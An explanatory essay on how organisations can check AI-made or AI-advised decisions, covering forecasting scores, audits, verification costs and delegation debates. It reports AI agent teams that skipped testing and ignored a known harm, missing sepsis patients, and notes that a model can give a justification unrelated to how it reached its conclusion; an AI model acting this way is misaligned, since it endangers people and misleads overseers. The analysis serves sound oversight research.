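Organisations make many decisions without ever finding out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Suppose an AI advises a supermarket chain to buy a smaller rival, and the chain does so. Three years later, the chain's profits are 10% higher. This doesn't show that the advice was right, because nobody knows what the profits would have been without the purchase.

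The chain also had to wait three years for even this much evidence, and luck affected the result, perhaps because another competitor went bankrupt in the meantime. People may disagree about what counts as success, since the owners want profits, the staff want to keep their jobs and the customers want low prices. The purchase also changed the market in which people now judge it. Other chains may have merged in response.

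A company that hires one of five finalists never sees the other four do the job. It also trains and supports the person it chose, which can make the choice look better than it was. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, contrast business strategy with chess, where the goal is fixed and anyone can verify who won. Managers have to act on judgements they can't validate until long afterwards, if at all.

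### Good decisions and good outcomes

A good decision is the best choice given what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. It can still have a bad outcome. Suppose a company pays $1 million for a 70% chance of earning $3 million. On average it gains $1.1 million, so this is a good decision if the company can afford the loss, but it has a 30% chance of losing the $1 million.

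A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If good decisions succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, one success raises the chance that a decision was good from 50% to only 60%. People tend to give outcomes more weight than this. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical and financial decisions that differed only in their outcomes. The students rated the same reasoning as better when the outcome was good.

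### Which decisions an organisation can test

How well an organisation can check a decision depends mainly on how often it makes similar ones and how soon it sees the results.

| Decision | How often | Best available check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checkout page to show | Thousands of times a day | Randomised trial | Effects that appear after the trial |
| How much bread to order | Daily | Sales and waste | How much more would have sold after the shelves were empty |
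| Whom to lend to | Hundreds of times a month | Repayments | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Whom to hire | A few times a year | Later performance | How the rejected candidates would have done |
| Whether to buy a rival | Once or twice a decade | Facts, forecasts and process | What would have happened otherwise |
| What the company should aim for | Rarely | None | Whether another aim would have been better |

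For the most frequent decisions, a randomised trial comes close to showing what would have happened under the other option. An online shop can assign each visitor at random to the old checkout page or to one that an AI designed. The visitors who see the old page serve as the comparison group, like the patients given a placebo in a drug trial.

Small improvements need large groups. If a share *p* of visitors buy with one page and a share *r* with the other, the number of visitors needed in each group is about

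7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)) / (*p* − *r*)²

A shop testing whether a change raises its purchase rate from 5% to 5.5% needs a little over 30,000 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. With 1,000 visitors a day, that takes about two months. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.25% takes about 122,000 visitors in each group. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, too few to run either trial.

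An AI can also design new pages faster than the shop can test them. If the shop separately tests 20 new pages that are no better than the old one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. The shop can guard against this by retesting the winner on new visitors. Even then, a two-month trial of purchases can't show whether the new page annoys people so much that they stop coming back a year later.

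Major decisions are too rare for an organisation to judge a decision-maker by track record. Even if somebody could eventually mark each one as right or wrong, it would take about 153 decisions to tell a decision-maker who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided 5% test. Someone who merely guesses would get 87 or more right about one time in twenty, while the better decision-maker would do so about four times in five. At four major decisions a year, this would take 38 years. Even an AI that was right 70% of the time would need about 37 decisions, or nine years, and by then the company would have replaced the model many times. Judging a track record is harder still in practice, because nobody can really mark a merger as right or wrong.

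### Checking the parts of a recommendation

A company can still check much of what goes into a rare decision. Suppose the AI's report on the supermarket purchase justifies a premium of $250 million over the rival's market value with savings of $30 million a year for ten years, "worth $300 million". Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, so at a discount rate of 8% a year the savings are worth about $201 million, which doesn't cover the premium. Someone with a spreadsheet can find this error in a minute. They can also check the number of shops against the rival's accounts, and the rival's debts against its loan agreements.

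The $30 million is different because it is a forecast. Before the purchase, the company can ask the AI for the probability of events that the company will be able to observe by a set date. For example, it can ask how likely it is that the savings will exceed $20 million in the first full year, or that at least 80% of the rival's shop managers will still be there after 12 months.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, each forecast's score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's result is the average of these scores, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

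Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives real figures. The company sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, and Polymarket is a market where people bet on events. The Democrat won each of these four races, so each score is the square of 1 minus the Democrat's forecast chance of winning.

| Race | Superforecasters | Score | Polymarket | Score |
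|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Kansas | 55% | 0.203 | 53% | 0.221 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Average | | 0.120 | | 0.169 |

Over all 16 races that Good Judgment scored, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters would have led either way. However, this was only one election, and the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did in all four of these races, so a single judgement about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

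The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event really has a chance *q* of happening and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* = *q*. The last term is due to luck. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one who exaggerates and says 100% scores 0.30.

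Luck evens out only over many forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an analysis in which a forecaster with added random errors still beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. A merger may provide ten or twenty dated forecasts, so a company has to combine scores from many projects to learn much about an AI's skill.

Forecasts can also influence what happens. If head office cuts a shop's budget because an AI predicted that the shop would fail, the cut may cause the failure and improve the AI's score. Harford (2026) warns in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make predictions to shape the future, not just to describe it. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the forecasts from the people whose actions could make them come true.

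### The forecast that nobody can score

To choose between buying the rival and leaving it alone, the company needs two forecasts. The AI might give profits a 70% chance of rising if the company buys and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The case for buying depends on the difference between these figures, but the company can only ever score one of them.

Scoring the same kind of forecast over many companies doesn't solve this. Alexander (2026) gives a political example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Someone might correctly forecast that the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. But a bad economy under a Republican president could be the reason the Democrats win, in which case electing them did no harm. Similarly, chains that buy rivals may do well afterwards because only chains already doing well can afford to buy them.

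A computer simulation can replay the same situation with a different choice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 24 AI models forecast events in a city-building game, a strategy game and a simulated epidemic. The researchers paused each simulation, asked the models questions and then typically ran it forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities.

In the strategy game, the models first forecast an event and then learned one new fact about the future. When the fact made a noticeable difference, they changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that none beat a simple method that ignored the fact and used the average from other games. In the epidemic, the models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign, and all 23 that answered every question beat a method that ignored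 the vaccine. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the models could probably do better, but a company's market is harder to describe than a game. Still, the results suggest that an AI can be right about which option is better and wrong about whether the gain justifies $250 million.

### Testing an AI on past cases

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so a company may want to test an AI on past decisions, but the AI may already have information about what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. Web pages can change while their listed dates stay the same, so a search limited to old pages can return new information. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff date. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. If a tester in 2025 asks whether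 Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 and says the answer is already known, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

A little leaked information has a large effect on a forecast's score. If it moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter of its original size. The Brier score therefore improves three quarters as much as it would if the AI had memorised the answer.

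Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't separate leaked answers from ordinary knowledge. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions whose answers came after the models' training cutoffs, so none could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's knowledge is most up to date near its cutoff. Testers need a baseline, such as a second model that can't have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in a similar way, or they can look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff.

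A company can avoid most of these problems by using its own unpublished records, or cases whose outcome nobody knows yet. Csaszar and colleagues took the second approach, using 30 technology projects that had started after the AI models' training cutoffs and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They asked the models, 346 managers and three trained investors which projects would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Combining people with AI did not improve on the best model alone.

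This is good evidence that AI can help compare investments, although 30 projects of one type is a small sample. But the task left out most of what makes strategy hard to check. Every project produced a result within weeks, everyone agreed on the measure, and the forecasts didn't affect what the projects raised. Even if a company tests an AI on its own past mergers, it has results only for the choices it made.

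### Reviewing how a decision was made

Courts have long had to judge business decisions without knowing the right answer. Under the *business judgment rule*, best known from the US state of Delaware, a court presumes that a company's directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was good for the company. Unless someone disproves this, the court won't replace the directors' judgement with its own, even if the company lost a lot of money. Judges are not business experts, and they know the outcome, which the directors didn't know when they decided. Directors would also avoid risks worth taking if they had to pay for every honest mistake.

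Two cases show that courts applying the rule judge the process separately from the result. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, when the shares had been trading at about $38. They decided in a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chairman, without having read the agreement or seen a study of the company's value. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though shareholders received far more than the market price. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 and dismissed him 14 months later with a payment of about $130 million. The courts criticised how the board had handled the appointment but ruled in 2006 that the directors were not liable.

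A company can review an AI's recommendation in a similar way. The reviewer asks whether the AI compared the purchase with other uses of the money, read the rival's loan agreements, and looked for evidence against the deal. The reviewer also asks whether the AI's supplier gains from one of the options. Most of these questions can be answered from a log of the files the AI opened and the calculations it ran. The AI's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can write a thorough justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

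People can also follow a process without thinking. After the Trans Union case, boards routinely paid banks for letters stating that a price was fair, and critics doubted how much these letters improved decisions. AI makes such paperwork almost free. Good process rules out careless decisions, but directors or an AI can study every document, consider every option and still choose wrongly.

Harford adds that the process of forecasting can be more valuable than the forecast. When experts and managers work through possible futures together, they learn things that will help them react later. If an AI does all of this work, the managers get a forecast without that practice.

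### How AI forecasters compare with experts

AI has recently matched, or nearly matched, the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its benchmark. According to Harford, the best systems scored 68.8 in October on an index where perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, so even the best forecasters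 are far from certain about most things.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they usually work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute corrects for differences in difficulty between the 2024 questions and today's, but accepts that this correction grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy betting markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), gives its suspicion some support. It examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that none had demonstrably beaten the market price they received, and neither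 had the superforecasters.

The most direct recent comparison of human and AI forecasters is a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where both answered the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually did better than every AI system.

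de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, doubted in 2025 that AI could compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks it is close. Alexander goes further and says that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equals" better than "beats". It also concerns forecasts of single events, and Alexander notes that nobody has yet shown the same skill for forecasts of what would happen under different choices.

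Two simulations of management suggest that AI was weaker at decisions than at forecasts, at least early in 2026. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) had AI agents and two experienced finance professionals manage a simulated company's money. The professionals' company survived every run and scored $152.2 million, nearly double the best agent's $78.8 million, though two people are a very small sample. The best agent used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, while an agent using the far larger Qwen3.5-397B kept its company solvent in only 20% of runs. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt them and to respond to competitors, faults that a reader would have missed by judging only the written strategies.

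### When a measure replaces the goal

An organisation often can't observe what it wants, so it chooses something it can count. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, counted how many products each household held and urged its branches to reach eight. The count was meant to measure how useful customers found the bank. Under pressure to meet sales quotas, thousands of employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the bank estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. Counting only the accounts that customers used would have revealed many of the false ones.

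A measure can miss its purpose even when nobody cheats. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm accurately predicted each patient's future medical costs. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

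Forecasting scores have the same weakness when people care about winning. Suppose a contest asks 20 questions whose answers all depend on who wins an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25, where 0 is perfect. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can instead answer as if one candidate were certain to win. That forecaster scores either 0 or 1, so their average is 0.5, twice as bad, but half the time they rank first with a perfect score. A company that picks the top-ranked AI may therefore be picking one that took a risky bet and got lucky.

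### Whether AI should decide when it is better on average

Some people would let AI make a decision whenever it does better than people on average, even if nobody can check the individual case. Human decisions are just as hard to check, and the human record is often poor. Harford recalls Philip Tetlock's finding that expert political forecasts were barely better than chance. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing experts' judgements in medicine and psychology with statistical rules, and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. If an AI chooses better investments than the managers do, a company that insists on human judgement ends up with worse investments.

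This argument works well for bread orders and checkout pages, where a company can measure the average and no single mistake matters much. It is weaker for large decisions, because the measured average can miss a rare disaster. Suppose a manager's decisions earn $1 million each, while each of an AI's decisions has a 99% chance of earning $1.2 million and a 1% chance of losing $50 million. The AI's true average is about $0.69 million, but a trial of 20 decisions has an 82% chance of including no disaster and making the AI look 20% better than the manager. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 decisions without a disaster to support a disaster rate below 1%.

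Even a correct average may not be enough to choose between the AI and the manager. If the rare loss were $15 million, the AI would earn about $1.04 million on average, more than the manager. A large company could accept the risk of that loss, but a company that would go bankrupt from it might reasonably prefer the manager.

People can also make rare, disastrous decisions, such as a ruinous company purchase, so a comparison with AI has to include these. But a company's managers don't all make the same mistake at once, whereas one AI model may advise hundreds of companies and could repeat its mistake across them. A good record on familiar questions also doesn't guarantee good forecasts when conditions change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, despite their record in geopolitics, underestimated recent AI progress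 more than AI experts did. Lee and colleagues found two opposite errors in AI models. In the city simulation, the models gave rare events an average chance of between 5% and 30%, when the true average was 1.5%. In the strategy game, they set their upper estimates for quantities such as a civilisation's growth far too low. An AI might therefore overestimate the dangers on a list and underestimate how far an ordinary trend could go.

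Judging decisions by whether they are "better on average" also requires agreement on what to average. Suppose an AI advises the supermarket chain to close 40 shops and correctly forecasts that profits will rise. One of the shops is the only place to buy food in a small town, so the owners gain at the town's expense. A more accurate forecast would not settle how much weight each deserves. The AI can estimate how many people would have to travel further and what it would cost to keep the shop open. Whether the chain should pay that cost depends on its aims, and people who agree on all the figures may still disagree about that.

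## Deciding how much to check and what the AI may do alone

The supermarket chain could let an AI answer customers' questions, pay suppliers and write food labels as well as advise on closing shops. Its staff could never check all of that, so the chain has to choose where to spend its checking time and which decisions to keep for people.

### Sorting outputs by what an error would do

For each kind of output, the chain can ask how much harm a serious error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how reliably the available check would catch it.

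| Output | A serious error | Can anyone undo it? | Available check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to customers | A wrong refund period | Yes, with an apology | A person reads the reply | Check a sample |
| Payments to suppliers | $5,000 goes to the wrong company | Sometimes | Compare with the order and delivery note | Check all |
| Allergy labels | A customer dies | No | Compare with the recipe, then test the product | Check all, in both ways |
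| Buying a rival | The chain loses hundreds of millions | No | Facts and forecasts only | The AI advises and the board decides |

An organisation can sometimes delegate a task to AI even when an error would do serious harm. An error on a label could kill someone, but the chain has strong checks for labels and can run them on every one. It has no comparable check for a decision to buy a rival. Sometimes the chain can make errors easier to undo, for example by holding each payment for a day before sending it.

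For ordinary errors, a calculation helps to decide whether to check every output or only a sample. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, a check catches a share *d* of the errors, and each error costs *L*, checking one output saves *edL* on average. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and a $2 check catches 90% of errors. Checking a payment where an error costs $5,000 saves $45 on average, so the check is well worthwhile. Checking a reply where an error costs $20 saves only 18 cents. Because the calculation uses averages, it isn't enough to decide cases where one error could kill someone or bankrupt the company.

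### What an audit of a sample can find

The chain needs to know the error rate before it can do this calculation. Suppose the AI sends 10,000 replies in a month, and someone reads 500 of them chosen at random and finds 5 wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. That means about 100 of the month's replies are wrong, though the number could be as low as 30 or as high as 230.

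The audit measures how reliable the AI is but leaves about 95% of the errors in place, because staff can correct only the five they found. That may be acceptable here, because reading all 10,000 replies would cost $20,000 and prevent at most about $2,000 of losses. The five errors may also help staff find others. If three of them misstate the refund period, software can pick out every reply that mentions refunds.

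The size of the batch hardly affects the precision of the estimate. Five errors in a random sample of 500 replies give almost the same interval for the error rate whether the batch contains 10,000 replies or a million, so the sample doesn't need to grow with the AI's output. At an error rate of 1%, though, a million replies would contain 10,000 errors.

Random samples often miss rare but dangerous errors. If one of the 10,000 replies wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is safe, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, and staff would have to read 9,500 replies to raise that chance to 95%. If there are ten such replies, the sample still has about a 60% chance of missing them all. It is far better to read every reply that mentions allergies. The rest still need a random sample, because a dangerous reply may not use the word.

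The audit will also underestimate the error rate if readers miss errors. For example, if they miss 20% of the errors planted in a test, finding five errors in the audit suggests a true rate of about 1.25%.

### Checking as the scarce resource

If the AI's output grows a hundredfold and staff can still read only 500 replies, the share they read falls from 5% to 0.05%. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a similar fall across the economy. They argue that once AI makes most work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can check.

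Their model gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

*wt* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the right answer becomes known, and *S* is the expert's experience. For a compiler error *t* is milliseconds, and for an investment in a new company it is years. The cost rises with *t* even if the expert spends only an hour on the check, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until then. Experience makes checking faster, but it can also make it dearer. If an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

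A company automates a task if doing so costs less than paying a person to do it, and has the work checked if the check fits its budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups, shown here with invented numbers for 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 30 ("Safe Industrial Zone") | 30 ("Runaway Risk Zone") |
| Expensive to automate | 20 ("Human Artisan Zone") | 20 ("Pure Tacit Zone") |

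Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table, the gap is 60 − 50, or 10 tasks. But AI could be doing 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check, so the gap can greatly understate the danger.

Companies may use AI for those 30 tasks anyway if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose a use of AI earns a company $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $200,000. If the company pays for only a tenth of any harm, it expects to gain $80,000 and goes ahead, while society expects to lose $100,000. Catalini and colleagues therefore want laws that make companies pay for the harm their AI causes, which would also give them a reason to spend more on checking.

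They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI outputs, because experts learn by doing routine work and AI is taking over that work. They cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers.

The model assumes that work is worthless or harmful if people lack the resources to check it, although unchecked work can be right, as about 99% of the chain's unread replies are. It also assumes that humans do most of the checking. Its formulas don't test either assumption.

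### Whether AI will make checking cheap too

If AI can do the checking, the cost of checking should fall with the price of computing. This has already happened in mathematics. A computer can check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about three minutes, using a program Claude wrote.

Catalini and colleagues include AI checkers in their model but warn that these can give false confidence. A checker may make the same mistakes as the AI whose work it checks. Kim and colleagues found that the AI models they compared often shared mistakes.

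Ma gives two further reasons why better AI won't be enough for scientific papers. First, people who want to publish as much as possible can keep using unreliable systems, however good the best ones become. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each one. The second reason is weaker, because an AI also has to write each paper separately, so whether checking can keep up depends on how much it costs relative to writing. If one AI writes a paper for $15 and another can check it for $5, checking can keep up with any number of papers, provided the $5 check is reliable, which is the difficult part.

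Ma's own remedy is to make papers easier to check. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim, but every reader has to work this out again from continuous prose. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a diagram in which claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions are separate items joined by links such as "supports" or "contradicts". The author does the extra work once, and each reader can then check one link at a time. But an AI could fill a blueprint with plausible but false links, so somebody still has to check them.

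Cheaper AI also can't shorten the wait for some answers, such as the results of the rentosertib trial. Checking will therefore probably become cheap where a machine can decide the answer, but stay scarce where people have to wait for the answer or decide what they want.

### Who checks inside a team of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of AI agents would check its own work. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model.

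One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The experiment therefore measured which compromise the agents chose.

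Teams of agents chose to miss more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will do on another.

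The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each programmer worked on one. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data, and so less likely to see that it missed patients. When an agent in a team noticed the problem, it was more likely than a single agent to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9.

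They then tried several changes to the team.

| Compared with an ordinary team | Additional share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both the document and the lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. Telling all eight that each was responsible for safety did not close the gap. Having agents review one another's parts did not close it either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The document and the lead together also worked best on the news task, though with one model they closed only part of the gap.

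These results come only from Claude models, and an AI judged from the records whether agents had avoided responsibility. Catching more cases also meant spending more, so the scores don't show that one program was better than another in every respect. Still, a company can apply the remedy at little cost by naming one agent to test the finished work and giving it the authority to fix the problems it finds. That agent may miss the same errors as its teammates, so a person still needs to audit a sample of the team's work.

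### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much people should ever delegate to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to such systems. According to Mills's unnamed sources, they reason that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to delegate to it. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

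Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide less well.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, even if another system would be more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thought some uses might need limits, including building more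 powerful AI. Axios stood by its report.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei later accused rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product. He called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

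Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take control of companies and governments, whether or not they want it to. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he urged his audience to reject this view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who holds it. He told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence exists.

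On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits, which would change over time, on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new level of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

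Amodei, Altman and Wang have all publicly opposed government by AI. They may disagree more about particular tasks, where Amodei's distinction is hard to apply. An AI that decides who gets a loan or leaves prison early both completes a task and exercises power over someone. The comparison with cars supports delegation only for decisions that are similarly easy to check. Cars make enough journeys for people to measure how often they crash, and a city can take a bad model off the road. A country that handed its government to an AI would have no such record to go on and might be unable to reverse the decision.

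### Whether an AI can be a director or a minister

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law didn't recognise the algorithm as a director, and in practice the firm treated it as an observer. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, has long required every director to be human. *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, says Delaware is now taking steps towards an "AI corporation".

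Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, reviews an article by Zhaoyi Li, who argues that an AI could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a director's. One obstacle is that an AI has no money or career to lose, whereas shareholders can sue a careless human director and courts can ban one. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* raises the same problem for research, where peer review has always assumed that others can question and punish authors.

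Directors who use AI remain responsible for what they decide. South African company law has no specific rules on how boards use AI, according to allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (2026), but directors' general duties still apply. Davison's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) reports a legal consultancy's warning that directors who simply adopt an AI's output as their decision may lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

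Directors may also come under pressure to use AI more. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) suggests that as AI lets boards analyse more information, shareholders may expect more of them. It also reports that 49% of directors are already reviewing which decisions people should keep. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that many boards use AI to summarise papers or challenge managers without any formal policy. A record of who decided what would help such a board defend itself. Eigner and colleagues propose a report of this kind for research. It lists which decisions came from a person and which from the AI, and the person confirms any doubtful entries.

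The best-known case in government is Albania's "virtual minister", an AI system called Diella. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and said it would make public contracts free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused.

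That ruling doesn't mean that an AI can be a minister. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court said that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. It rejected the case largely because the members had no right to bring it and the court could not review the kind of provisions they challenged. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, the decrees had not created a new ministry.

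Companies have also failed to pass responsibility to an AI. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and claim a discount for bereaved travellers afterwards. When Moffatt sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.
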